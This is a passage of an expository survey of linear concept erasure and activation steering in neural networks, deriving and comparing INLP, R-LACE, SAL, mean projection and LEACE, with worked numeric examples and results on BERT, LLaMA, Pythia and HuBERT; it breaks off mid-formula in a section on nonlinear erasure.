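# Composable concept edits in neural networks: erasing one concept, keeping another, and activation steering

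## Concepts inside a model, and what it means to edit them

Concept editing changes the internal activations of a trained neural network to remove, preserve, strengthen or replace a chosen concept, such as gender, sentiment or refusal. The edit needs no retraining and is usually a short formula that engineers apply to the activations while the network runs, or to stored vectors that another program will use later.

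One reason to edit concepts is fairness. A firm that screens CVs, for example, may need a classifier that cannot draw on gender. Researchers also erase concepts to find out what a model relies on. If deleting part-of-speech information makes a language model worse at predicting text, then the model was using that information, provided the edit removed nothing else. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced a widely used erasure method, covers both uses. Edits can also control a particular behaviour in a finished model, such as making it less toxic or more truthful. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists such modification among the field's goals, alongside monitoring models for dangerous reasoning and predicting how they will act in new situations. *Pragmatic interpretability* (Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025) describes an effort of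 perhaps 30 to 60 full-time researchers who use steering and probes on concrete safety problems without waiting for a complete account of how a network works.

### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, first turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates the vector, and a final step converts the result into probabilities for the next token. The vector for one token at one layer is called the activation, x.

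*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream through a linear map and adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. It has hundreds of coordinates in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Because layers only add to the stream, anything an edit adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this.

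The stream also has no preferred axes. If we rotate it and adjust every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model behaves as before. So we have no reason to expect a single coordinate, such as coordinate 17, to mean anything by itself. If the stream represents a concept, it is more likely to do so along a direction, which is a weighted mix of many coordinates.

### Finding a concept in an activation

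A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to predict a concept label z. A linear probe scores an activation x using only a weighted sum, w·x + b. With w = (2, −1) and b = 0, the activation (3, 1) scores 5 and the activation (0, 4) scores −4, so the probe predicts that the concept is present only in the first.

A probe's accuracy depends heavily on how its designer frames the concept. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for "black stone or white stone" reached 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone or your stone" reached 99% on the same model.

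A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) tests for use by swapping a direction's coordinate from one input into another and measuring how much the output changes. A probe can put large weight on a direction that is causally inert, meaning that the swap barely changes the output. It is easy to confuse finding information in a model with showing that the model uses it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half were worded in a way that could imply a stronger causal claim than the method supported.

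The mean-difference vector is simpler than a probe because it needs no training. Suppose two activations with the concept are (3, 2) and (5, 2), and two without it are (1, 0) and (1, 2). The averages are (4, 2) and (1, 1), and subtracting the second from the first gives the vector (3, 1). *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) used this method to find a direction separating true statements from false ones, and the method identified such directions better than other linear probes did.

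Cross-covariance, Cov(x, z), measures how each coordinate of x varies with the label z. For a yes/no label that holds for a fraction p of the data, it equals p(1 − p) times the mean-difference vector. In the four-point example, that gives ¼ × (3, 1) = (0.75, 0.25). The two vectors therefore point in the same direction for binary concepts, but cross-covariance also works for labels with many classes or continuous values.

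A probe's weights can point in a different direction from the mean difference. Suppose a larger data set has the same mean difference, (3, 1), but its coordinates are uncorrelated with variances 9 and 1. A least-squares probe divides each entry of the mean difference by that coordinate's variance, so it points along (1/3, 1). The first coordinate gets less weight because a unit step in a noisier coordinate is weaker evidence. Whitening the data makes the two directions match. Here that means dividing the first coordinate by 3, after which the mean difference is (1, 1) and the probe points the same way. In general, whitening multiplies x by the inverse square root of its covariance matrix, which also removes any correlations.

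*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) explains why the disagreement arises. Under a change of coordinates A, a mean-difference vector v becomes Av, while probe weights w become A⁻ᵀw. Software stores both as lists of d numbers, but they are different kinds of object, and treating one as the other requires a definition of length and angle, which whitening derives from the data.

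The last tool is the projection, a linear map that has the same effect applied twice as applied once. The map (a, b) → (0, b) deletes the direction (1, 0), its kernel, and leaves the direction (0, 1), its range, unchanged. The projection is orthogonal because its kernel and range are perpendicular. The map (a, b) → (b, b) also deletes (1, 0), but it leaves (1, 1) unchanged, which is at 45 degrees to the kernel, so this projection is oblique. Projections that delete the same direction can therefore preserve different ones, and much of the work on preservation is about choosing well what to preserve.

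### The linear representation hypothesis

All these tools treat a concept as a direction or a flat subspace. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks store concepts that way. Its classic illustration comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". Even for word vectors, the evidence depended on the test. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, scored 75% on one collection of analogies and under 30% on a larger one.

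The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, that all features are linear directions, has clear counterexamples. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that the language model Mistral 7B represents the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. On this circle, "very early on Monday" is shifted towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes the strong form as almost certainly false for transformer language models, but finds ample evidence that directions approximate some human-interpretable features well over a useful range.

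The weak form, that some features are linear, cannot be refuted, because any counterexample can count as one of the other features. Lee and colleagues propose stating the claim separately for each combination of model, layer, feature and data set, and specifying whether it concerns what a linear probe can read or what the model uses. Yao and colleagues add that even work on one concept can shift between versions of the claim. In a well-known study of refusal, Arditi and colleagues added a mean-difference vector to activations, an edit that depends on the vector's length, and also projected the vector out, which depends only on its direction. Both edits worked, but the success of one is not automatically evidence for the other.

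The hypothesis is a working assumption. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) describes the whole practice of reading and controlling models through their activations as resting on it. If it fails for some model and layer, the measured effects of an edit there still stand, but there is less reason to expect a linear edit to be the right tool. There is limited theoretical support, because the main proofs that training favours linear structure cover only the final layer. The survey by Lee and colleagues finds that probes and steering usually work best in the middle layers, where the support for editing is experimental.

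*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of linearly stored and linearly readable features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. But a space of d dimensions holds only d mutually perpendicular directions, so a model that stores more than d concepts must let some of their directions overlap. An edit along one of these overlapping directions will also affect the other concepts it overlaps with.

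### Erasure, preservation and steering as conditions

An edit is a function f that replaces x with f(x). Erasure of a concept z requires

Cov(f(x), z) = 0.

A theorem in *LEACE* justifies this. Zero cross-covariance is equivalent to every class having the same average activation, and to linear guardedness, which means that no linear classifier predicts z better than a constant guess. Equal averages imply guardedness because the loss functions usually used to train classifiers are convex. Under a convex loss, a linear classifier does no better than it would if each activation were replaced by its class average. When the averages are equal, this replacement makes all the activations identical, so the classifier can only make a constant guess.

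Mapping every activation to the same point would satisfy the erasure condition, so methods also keep the edit small, typically by minimizing the average squared distance between f(x) and x. LEACE is the formula for the affine map f(x) = Px + b that erases the concept with the smallest such distance. For affine maps, the erasure condition becomes P Cov(x, z) = 0.

Preservation of a second label y requires

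Cov(f(x), y) = Cov(x, y).

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, impose this condition together with erasure in their method, SPLINCE. They conjecture that the task-relevant information lies in the directions that vary linearly with y. The condition protects only the information in those directions.

Steering has the form f(x) = x + αv, where α is the steering strength and v is commonly a mean-difference vector, as in *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026). Adding the same vector to every activation shifts all the averages equally and leaves every covariance unchanged. A steered model may express a concept far more or far less, but z is just as easy to detect with a probe once the probe's threshold is readjusted. Steering is therefore a different operation from erasure, even when both start from the same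 vector.

A two-dimensional example shows how the conditions can conflict. The activations are whitened with mean zero, Cov(x, z) = (1, 0), and Cov(x, y) = (0.6, 0.8). In the CV case, z could be gender and y a profession in which one gender predominates. The simplest labels with these covariances are the graded labels z = x₁ and y = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, whose correlation is 0.6. Deleting the first coordinate erases z, and the activation (2, 1) becomes (0, 1). But Cov(f(x), y) is now (0, 0.8), so the edit violates preservation. For that activation, a fixed readout of y with weights (0.6, 0.8) falls from 2.0 to 0.8.

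This damage to one concept from an edit aimed at another is called interference. Steering can also cause it. For example, adding (1, 0) to an activation raises the readout of y by 0.6. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a definition of a concept vector that rules out interference, since moving along the vector must leave the probability of another concept unchanged. Whether an overlap counts as damage depends on the purpose of the edit. Holstege and colleagues give the example of removing gender bias while keeping grammatical gender, where only the person making the edit can say what separates the two.

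Erasure can also fall short through leakage, where z remains predictable afterward. For example, suppose activations are one-dimensional, with every input without the concept at 0 and the inputs with it split evenly between −1 and +1. Both averages are 0, so guardedness holds and a linear probe trained with a convex loss learns a weight of zero. But squaring the activation recovers z perfectly. Even a threshold set by hand at 0.5 labels three quarters of a balanced sample correctly, which is possible because the theorem limits loss, not accuracy. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points to another source of leakage. Practitioners estimate the covariances from a sample, and guardedness on that sample does not necessarily extend to new data.

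### What it can mean for edits to compose

When people say that two edits compose, they can mean at least three things: that the effects add up, so applying both gives the sum of what each does alone; that the order makes no difference; or that neither edit damages the other's target. Two edits can meet the first two conditions but not the third. In the two-dimensional example, steering along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) gives the same activation in either order, and the two shifts add exactly, but each also moves the other concept's readout by 0.6.

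Erasing two concepts can also fail if it is done in the wrong order. Suppose one orthogonal projection deletes z's direction, (1, 0), and another deletes y's direction, (0.6, 0.8), both fitted on the original activations. Deleting z and then y leaves the activations with zero covariance with z, but deleting y and then z leaves a covariance of (0, −0.48). This happens because the first projection changes the direction of the covariance with z, and the second removes only the component along (1, 0).

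Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, turned two of these meanings into measurements. They define an intervention as composable if it doesn't interfere with the success of earlier or later ones. Their order-free error is the shortfall from a perfect score in the better of the two orders, and their order sensitivity is the gap between the scores in the two orders. They tested 417 combinations of factual editing, unlearning and compression, mainly on Llama-3 8B. Order often mattered a great deal, and the best order depended on the method. Editing facts first worked better with the compression method GPTQ, while compressing first worked better with AWQ. These interventions change a model's weights, so the results provide little evidence about activation edits, though the same measures can be applied directly to such edits.

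It is much less clear when activation edits can be combined. Joshi and colleagues observe that task vectors, the weight changes from fine-tuning on a task, combine linearly, while edits to individual facts do not. They add that researchers have not yet established when steering vectors combine linearly. They ask when edits to representations compose additively, and whether geometry, such as the overlap between features, can predict the failures. An algebra of interventions, with rules such as closure and associativity, would help determine when composition is well defined.

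Joshi and colleagues' remaining question is whether more identifiable concepts also give more reliable control in combination. A concept is identifiable to the extent that the available data and assumptions determine it. If sentiment and topic always change together in the examples, no method can determine from those examples which direction represents which. More identifiable concepts probably would give more reliable control, since a vector that mixes two concepts will interfere with any edit aimed at either.

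Barez's *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a research agenda from the University of Oxford, proposes a system in which a doctor might object that a medical model gives too much weight to a patient's age. An AI agent then chooses among feature steering, concept erasure, weight editing and other tools. It tries the candidates in parallel on held-out cases, measures how often each fixes the problem and what else each disturbs, and applies the best one permanently. Verification includes a "whack-a-mole" check for the old behaviour in a new form, such as reliance on date of birth once age is gone.

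Permanent corrections accumulate, as Barez acknowledges, so composition becomes a practical problem even when each edit is sound by itself. The planned scan for side effects uses broad capability benchmarks, but Kolbeinsson and colleagues found that general benchmark scores poorly predict whether one intervention still works after another is applied. An agent of this kind would therefore need to rerun the specific test for every earlier correction each time it makes a new one.

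## Removing a concept with a linear projection

To erase a concept with a projection, we must choose which directions to delete and which to leave fixed. Between 2020 and 2023, researchers reduced the number of directions deleted for a yes/no concept from hundreds to one, and then found an exact rule for which directions to leave fixed.

One small data set can illustrate all their methods. Its activations have two uncorrelated coordinates with mean zero and variances 4 and 1. Half the inputs have the concept, and their mean activation minus that of the other half is (1.2, 1.2). The cross-covariance between the activations and the concept label is a quarter of this difference, (0.3, 0.3), so it lies along (1, 1).

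### Iterative nullspace projection

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP trains a linear classifier to predict each activation's discrete label, then projects every activation onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors that its weights score at zero. The classifier can no longer predict the label because it gives every projected activation the same score. A new classifier trained on the projected activations may still succeed, so INLP repeats both steps until no new classifier beats guessing the most common class.

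Ravfogel and colleagues proved that successive classifiers have perpendicular weights, and that the product of all the projections is therefore also a projection. Its range is the set of vectors that every classifier in the series scores at zero. For a yes/no label, each round removes at most one dimension.

One round of INLP is usually not enough. In the example, a least-squares classifier gives the noisier first coordinate less weight, so its weights point along (1, 4). Deleting that direction moves every activation onto the line through the origin and (4, −1). The two averages still differ by about (0.85, −0.21), so a second classifier can still predict the label. Its weights must point along that line, and because the example has only two dimensions, deleting this second direction sends every activation to zero and removes all other information along with the concept.

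The first test of INLP used GloVe vectors for the 7,500 most male-associated words, the 7,500 most female-associated words and 7,500 neutral words. A linear classifier separated the two genders perfectly before the edit, but its accuracy was 49.3% after 35 rounds of INLP. Removing ten hand-picked directions, such as "woman" minus "man", left accuracy at 80.7%, while ten rounds of INLP, which learns its directions, reduced it to 54.4%.

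Another test used BERT, an early transformer language model, and a collection of short online biographies labelled with gender and profession. This collection became the standard test for later methods. INLP used 300 classifiers to remove gender from BERT's vectors. Accuracy at predicting profession fell from 80.9% to 75.2%, and bias, measured as the root mean square of the true-positive-rate gap across professions, fell from 0.184 to 0.095. For nurses, the gap is the difference between the shares of male and female nurses whom the profession classifier correctly labels as nurses.

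Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions. The two-dimensional example suggests that INLP may instead need many directions because it deletes the wrong ones.

### The adversarial game of R-LACE

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, confirmed this. Each round of INLP deletes the direction that best predicts the label, which is generally not the direction whose deletion does the most harm to prediction. They searched for the latter directly, by setting up a game between a linear predictor with weights θ and an orthogonal projection P that deletes k dimensions:

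min over θ, max over P of Σ ℓ(zₙ, θᵀPxₙ).

Here ℓ is the predictor's loss, xₙ and zₙ are the activation and label of example n, and the user chooses k. If the predictor is a least-squares regression, the game has an exact solution. P deletes the cross-covariance direction, which is (1, 1) in the example, and the best prediction after that is the average label.

Classification has no such formula. The set of allowed projections is also hard to search, because a weighted average of two projections is usually not a projection. R-LACE, the relaxed version of the game, therefore allows any symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and sum to the rank of the allowed projections. It alternates between a gradient step that improves the predictor and a gradient step on P that makes the predictor worse, then moves P back to the nearest allowed matrix. This search is not guaranteed to erase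 the concept completely.

On biographies encoded with BERT, R-LACE deleted a single direction and reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on gender from 99.3% to 52.5%. Always guessing the larger group would give 53.5%. Accuracy on profession fell only from 79.1% to 78.9%. With INLP, gender accuracy was still 99.0% after one round. It fell to 53.2% after a hundred rounds, but accuracy on profession also dropped to 71.9%.

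Ravfogel and colleagues also tried the main alternative at the time, fine-tuning BERT against an adversary trained to predict gender. The adversary's accuracy was near chance by the end of training, but newly trained classifiers still recovered gender with over 99% accuracy.

### Spectral removal and mean projection

The regression case of the game already had a simple solution, which two groups showed also works well for classification. Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, estimate the cross-covariance matrix between activations and labels and apply a singular value decomposition. This gives pairs of directions, one in the activations and one in the labels, ordered by how strongly the two vary together. Their method, spectral attribute removal (SAL), deletes the top k activation directions with an orthogonal projection. They choose the smallest k for which the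 largest singular value exceeds the (k+1)th by a set factor.

SAL learned its projection for the BERT biographies in 0.35 seconds, while INLP took 35 minutes. Accuracy at predicting profession fell from 80% to 78% with SAL and to 69% with INLP, though INLP reduced the gender gap more, to 0.06, compared with 0.09 for SAL. A low gap can be misleading, because a classifier that is nearly guessing treats both groups alike. In a test of predicting tweet sentiment, where sentiment and the writer's dialect group were strongly associated, INLP cut the gap from 0.40 to 0.01, but accuracy fell from 72% to 52%. SAL kept accuracy at 72% and reduced the gap to 0.18.

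When SAL was applied to GloVe, deleting one direction did not affect gender accuracy, while deleting two reduced it to 50.2%. This seems odd, because with a yes/no label and centred data the cross-covariance has only one direction, so one deletion should have been enough. The vectors were probably not centred, in which case the strongest direction is mostly the overall average activation, and the difference between the groups comes second.

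*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) starts from the mean-difference vector instead. If u is that vector scaled to length one, mean projection replaces x with x − (x·u)u. For a label with n classes, it uses n − 1 such directions. On GloVe, one mean projection had the same effect as 10 to 15 INLP projections.

They also explained why INLP raised GloVe's agreement with human judgements of word similarity from 0.373 to 0.489. The improvement came from deleting many directions of any kind and had nothing to do with gender. Mean projection alone brought no such gain, but adding random projections after it did.

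The previous section's example showed that a threshold can beat guessing even when the averages are equal, and outliers make this weakness of mean projection worse. Suppose every activation without the concept is at 0, while nine in ten of those with it are at 1 and the tenth is at −9. Both means are 0, so mean projection deletes nothing, yet a threshold at 0.5 classifies 95% of a balanced sample correctly. Haghighatkhah and colleagues judged erasure by the number of misclassifications, and by that standard mean projection fails here. They instead replace each mean with a Tukey median, a central point that a few extreme values cannot move far. This guarantees a minimum number of misclassifications, but finding the exact Tukey median takes too much computation in hundreds of dimensions.

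### Why guardedness, equal means and zero covariance coincide

Neither group had proved that its method blocks every linear classifier. *LEACE* supplied the proof, using a definition of guardedness based on loss instead of misclassifications.

The link between covariance and averages is simple algebra. If zⱼ is 1 for inputs in class j and 0 otherwise, then

Cov(x, zⱼ) = P(class j) × (average of x in class j − overall average of x).

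Every class has some probability above zero, so the covariances all vanish exactly when every class average equals the overall average.

The convexity argument from the previous section shows that equal averages imply guardedness. The converse follows from looking at how a classifier would start to learn. Take a logistic classifier for a yes/no label that holds for a fraction p of the inputs. Set its weights w to zero and its constant term so that it predicts p for everything, which is the best constant guess. The slope of its average loss with respect to w is then

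E[(p − z)x] = −Cov(x, z).

If the covariance is not zero, moving w a small step along Cov(x, z) lowers the loss, so a linear classifier does better than the constant guess. Guardedness therefore requires zero covariance, and the three conditions are equivalent.

Mean projection therefore guarantees linear guardedness on the data used to compute the averages. SAL does too if it deletes every direction in the cross-covariance, and for a yes/no label the two methods are identical. INLP reaches guardedness only once the directions it has deleted happen to span the mean difference.

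### Deriving LEACE

Guardedness requires the projection's kernel to contain the columns of the cross-covariance matrix, but it doesn't restrict the range. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) uses the range that changes the activations least.

For a single label z, c denotes Cov(x, z) and Σ denotes the covariance matrix of the activations x, which we assume for now have mean zero. The edit subtracts a linear function Qx from x. To erase the concept, Qx must have the same covariance with z as x does, which means Qc = c. Subject to this constraint, we want to minimize the expected squared change, E‖Qx‖².

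This total is a sum over coordinates, so we can solve for each row of Q separately. Row i gives the amount to subtract from coordinate i. That amount is a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, its covariance with z must equal cᵢ, and its variance should be as small as possible. The best choice is a multiple of the least-squares prediction of z, which has weights Σ⁻¹c. Any other weighted sum with the same covariance with z equals that multiple plus a remainder uncorrelated with it, and the remainder only adds variance. Scaling the prediction to the required covariance and stacking the rows gives

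f(x) = x − c (cᵀΣ⁻¹x) / (cᵀΣ⁻¹c).

LEACE measures the concept using the weights of the least-squares probe and subtracts it along the mean difference. The previous section distinguished these two kinds of object.

The general formula covers labels with many classes and activations with any mean:

f(x) = x − W⁺ΠW(x − E[x]).

W is the whitening matrix, W⁺ undoes the whitening, and Π is the orthogonal projection onto the directions in which the whitened activations vary with z. The formula whitens the activation, isolates the part related to z, undoes the whitening and subtracts the result from the original activation. For a label with k classes, this removes at most k − 1 dimensions. Each row was a separate problem, so giving some coordinates more weight would not change the answer. *LEACE* proves that the same map is the smallest edit under every distance measure that comes from an inner product.

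In the example, the probe weights Σ⁻¹c point along (1, 4), and scaling them gives the score 0.2x₁ + 0.8x₂. LEACE subtracts this score from both coordinates, so its matrix is

[[0.8, −0.8], [−0.2, 0.2]].

LEACE sends (1, 1) to zero, as erasure requires, and sends the activation (2, 1) to (0.8, −0.2). Its score, 0.2 times the first coordinate plus 0.8 times the second, has variance 0.04 × 4 + 0.64 × 1 = 0.8. LEACE subtracts this score from both coordinates, so the expected squared change is 1.6. Mean projection and SAL use the perpendicular projection, which subtracts the plain average of the two coordinates instead. That average has variance 1.25, so the expected squared change is 2.5. LEACE changes the activations less because it gives most of the weight to the second coordinate, which has lower variance. Two rounds of INLP set both coordinates to zero, for an expected squared change of 5.

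LEACE and the first round of INLP move the activations onto the same line through (4, −1), and differ only in the direction they move them. INLP moves them along the probe's weights, (1, 4), which leaves the two averages different, while LEACE moves them along the mean difference, (1, 1), which makes the averages equal.

An oblique projection can also use one coordinate to rebuild part of another. In an example from *LEACE*, x₁ and z are independent and each is −1 or +1 with equal probability, while x₂ = x₁ + z. All the information about z is in x₂. The best perpendicular projection sets x₂ to zero, with an expected squared change of 2. LEACE replaces x₂ with a copy of x₁, which also removes all information about z but halves the expected squared change.

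A drawback of the formula is that scaling c up or down does not change the result. If the averages in the two-coordinate example differed by (0.012, 0.012) instead of (1.2, 1.2), the matrix would be the same and the size of the edit would still be 1.6. In a finite sample, even a label unrelated to the activations will have a small nonzero covariance with them, and LEACE will delete a whole direction to remove it.

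Oracle LEACE, from the same paper, makes a smaller change but requires the label of every input at the time of the edit. It shifts all inputs in a class by the same amount, so that the class average matches the overall average. In the example the change is 0.72, and it gets smaller as the difference between the groups does. But applications such as screening new CVs usually have no labels.

Two projections with the same kernel leave exactly the same set of linear scores available to a newly trained probe, even if their ranges differ. LEACE therefore has no advantage over SAL or mean projection for such a probe. It is better for components that are not retrained, such as an existing classifier or the later layers of a language model, because they still need activations close to the originals.

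### The first experiments with LEACE

The main evidence for how much LEACE improved on earlier methods is still the 2023 experiments, which used models that are now old. On the BERT biographies, LEACE reduced linear gender prediction to chance and ran about a hundred times faster than R-LACE. Accuracy at predicting profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gender gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the profession classifier on the erased vectors raised its accuracy to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158, undoing about two thirds of the improvement. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees that the erased vectors have the same average for men and women across all biographies, but not within a single profession such as nursing.

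The next experiments measured how much BERT relies on parts of speech when it predicts words. They used amnesic probing, which deletes a property from one layer and measures the loss of accuracy. With 18 part-of-speech tags, LEACE deleted 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP deleted 360 and still left a classifier able to do better than always guessing the most common tag. With INLP the damage peaked at layer 6, while with LEACE it was mild until layer 8 and peaked at layer 11. Damage from an edit that removes 360 dimensions is hard to attribute to any one property.

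Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, checked this with controls. They removed 41 grammatical dependency labels and compared each edit with the same number of random projections. BERT's accuracy at predicting words started at 94.1%. INLP used 779 projections and reduced it to 8.7%, but 779 random projections reduced it to 4.7%. The base version of BERT has only 768 coordinates in its activations, so both edits left little of the original information. Mean projection and LEACE each used 41 projections and reduced accuracy to 79.5% and 86.8%, while their random controls left it near 94%, which is good evidence that the dependency labels themselves mattered. LEACE reduced accuracy less, as we would expect, because it makes the smallest possible edit and nobody retrained BERT's later layers.

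LEACE does so little damage that it can be applied at every layer of a model, which *LEACE* calls concept scrubbing. An edit at one layer changes the activations at all later ones, so erasers fitted separately on the unedited model could miss the concept when they run together. Concept scrubbing therefore fits an eraser on the first layer, applies it, passes the erased activations to the second layer, fits an eraser there, and continues to the last layer.

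The experiment scrubbed part-of-speech information from LLaMA and Pythia, two families of language models. It fitted the erasers on about four million tokens and measured prediction loss, in bits per byte of text, on another four million.

| Model | No edit | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Word frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
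| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

The last column gives the loss of a predictor that uses only token frequencies. Deleting random directions barely changed the models' loss, while deleting part-of-speech directions raised it substantially. *LEACE* takes this as strong evidence that the models rely on part-of-speech information. SAL, which deletes the same kind of directions with an orthogonal projection, raised the loss far more, so an experiment with SAL alone would have overstated this reliance.

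The LEACE figures may overstate it as well. Pythia 12B ended up worse than the predictor that ignores context. Losing part-of-speech information alone should not have that effect, so some of the increase probably comes from later layers receiving activations unlike any in training.

Scrubbing also ran into a practical problem, because oblique projections can lengthen a vector. In the two-coordinate example, LEACE sends (1, −1) to the longer vector (1.6, −0.4). In early runs, activations at some layers of some models grew until the program failed. The fix was to mix the LEACE matrix with the SAL matrix, an orthogonal projection that never lengthens a vector, whenever the edit would have increased the total variance. The mixture still erases the concept, because both matrices send the cross-covariance to zero.

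### Erasure on new data

If we fit LEACE on a set of activations and train a logistic probe on the same activations after erasure, the probe will give every activation the same score. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that LEACE guarantees this result on the data it was fit on, so the probe's failure is not evidence that the erasure will hold on other data.

In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) used one data set to find a concept's subspace, another to train the probes, and a third to test them. They compared five ways of finding the subspace. Two take it from a trained classifier, either logistic regression or linear discriminant analysis, which finds directions that separate the classes well relative to the spread within each class. The other three are the principal components of the class averages, the cross-covariance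 as in SAL, and LEACE.

For gender in BERT, a probe restricted to either the logistic regression subspace or the LEACE subspace predicted gender with 99.3% accuracy. Deleting the logistic regression subspace still let a new probe reach 98.7%, while deleting the LEACE subspace reduced this to 58.6%. BERT evidently stores gender redundantly, and more than one subspace contains enough information to predict it. A claim about "the gender direction", such as the angle it makes with some other concept, may therefore hold for one method of finding it and fail for another.

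Interference also depended on which concept was erased. Erasing gender with LEACE raised the error on profession only from 25.3% to 26.5%, but erasing profession, which has 28 classes, raised the error on gender from 0.9% to 15.1%.

They repeated the comparison on HuBERT, a speech model, using the speech sound in each frame and the speaker's identity as the two concepts. The table shows the percentage accuracy of a linear probe predicting each concept on unseen data.

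| Concept | Model | Before erasure | After LEACE | Majority guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profession | BERT | 74.7 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Gender | BERT | 99.1 | 58.6 | 53.5 |
| Gender | BERT fine-tuned on profession | 96.1 | 68.5 | 53.5 |
| Speech sound | HuBERT | 87.8 | 29.6 | 7.8 |
| Speaker | HuBERT | 79.9 | 54.4 | 2.7 |

Only the profession result matches the theorem's guarantee. Gender leakage was small in the original BERT and much larger after fine-tuning, although the biographies were the same. For speech sounds, the methods based on class averages and on cross-covariance leaked 29.6%, exactly as much as LEACE. This is expected because all three delete nearly the same directions and the probes were newly trained. Reducing this leakage would require estimating the directions to delete more accurately or deleting more of them, and a better choice of range cannot reduce it.

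Speaker identity was the hardest concept to erase because the 40 speakers used to fit the eraser were different from the 40 used to test it, and the directions that distinguish one group of people don't necessarily distinguish another. When Naowarat and colleagues fitted LEACE on the probe's own training data, leakage fell to the level of always guessing the most common speaker, as the theorem predicts. When they fitted it on 1,172 other speakers and deleted 40 dimensions, leakage was still 39.7%. Deleting 500 of HuBERT's 768 dimensions reduced leakage to 6.9% but raised the error rate on speech sounds from 12.2% to 17.1%. Deleting 700 reduced leakage to 3.7% but raised the error rate to 36.6%.

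## Removing what a nonlinear classifier can still find

A nonlinear classifier can still predict a linearly guarded concept if the classes differ in something other than their averages, such as their spread. Suppose one-dimensional activations follow a bell curve centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 1 for inputs without the concept and 3 for inputs with it. Activations far from 0 mostly come from inputs with the concept, so a nonlinear classifier can predict that the concept is present whenever the activation is more than 1.57 from 0. It classifies 88% of the inputs without the concept correctly and 60% of those with it, or 74% of a balanced sample.

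Real activations have differences of this kind. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) applied LEACE to activations from 13 language models and then trained a small neural network to predict the erased concept. Across three concepts, the network beat always guessing the majority class by more than 18 points of accuracy on average. It still did so by about nine points when they also removed the main differences in covariance between the classes, which correspond to the unequal spreads in the example.

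### Kernels and independence

An early remedy was to add coordinates before applying linear erasure. If we replace x with (x, x²), the class averages in the example become (0, 1) and (0, 9), and linear erasure can remove the difference. A kernel method does this with a very large number of extra coordinates, φ(x), without computing them, because a kernel function gives the inner product of φ(x) and φ(x′) directly. In 2022, Ravfogel and colleagues built a kernel version of R-LACE, and Shao and colleagues did the same for SAL.

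Protecting a concept from classifiers that use one kernel does not guarantee protection from those that use another. Suppose inputs without the concept are at −1 or +1 with equal probability. Of the inputs with the concept, half are at 0, a quarter are at −√2 and a quarter are at +√2. The averages of x and x² are 0 and 1 in both classes, so an eraser that uses (x, x²) has nothing to remove. But the score 2x² − x⁴ is 1 for every input without the concept and 0 for every input with it, so a classifier whose kernel also includes x⁴ can separate the classes perfectly.

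Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, explain that kernel erasure prevents linear classifiers from finding the concept in the edited φ(x), but a nonlinear classifier can still find it. Removing the covariance between φ(x) and the concept label would make them independent only if φ(x) were roughly Gaussian.

An edit blocks every classifier only if the edited activation is statistically independent of z, meaning that it has the same distribution in every class. Density-matching methods such as LEOPARD (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) try to achieve this directly by aligning the whole distributions of the classes. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) compared their own method with LEOPARD and other baselines on the BERT biographies. They found that the older methods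 either lost much more accuracy on profession or left gender much easier to predict than theirs did.

Other recent methods minimize a measure of dependence, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). It takes the cross-covariance between the kernel coordinates of the activation and those of the label, and adds up its squared singular values. With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/σ²), HSIC is zero exactly when the activation and the label are independent. For n examples the estimate is

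trace(KHLH) / n²,

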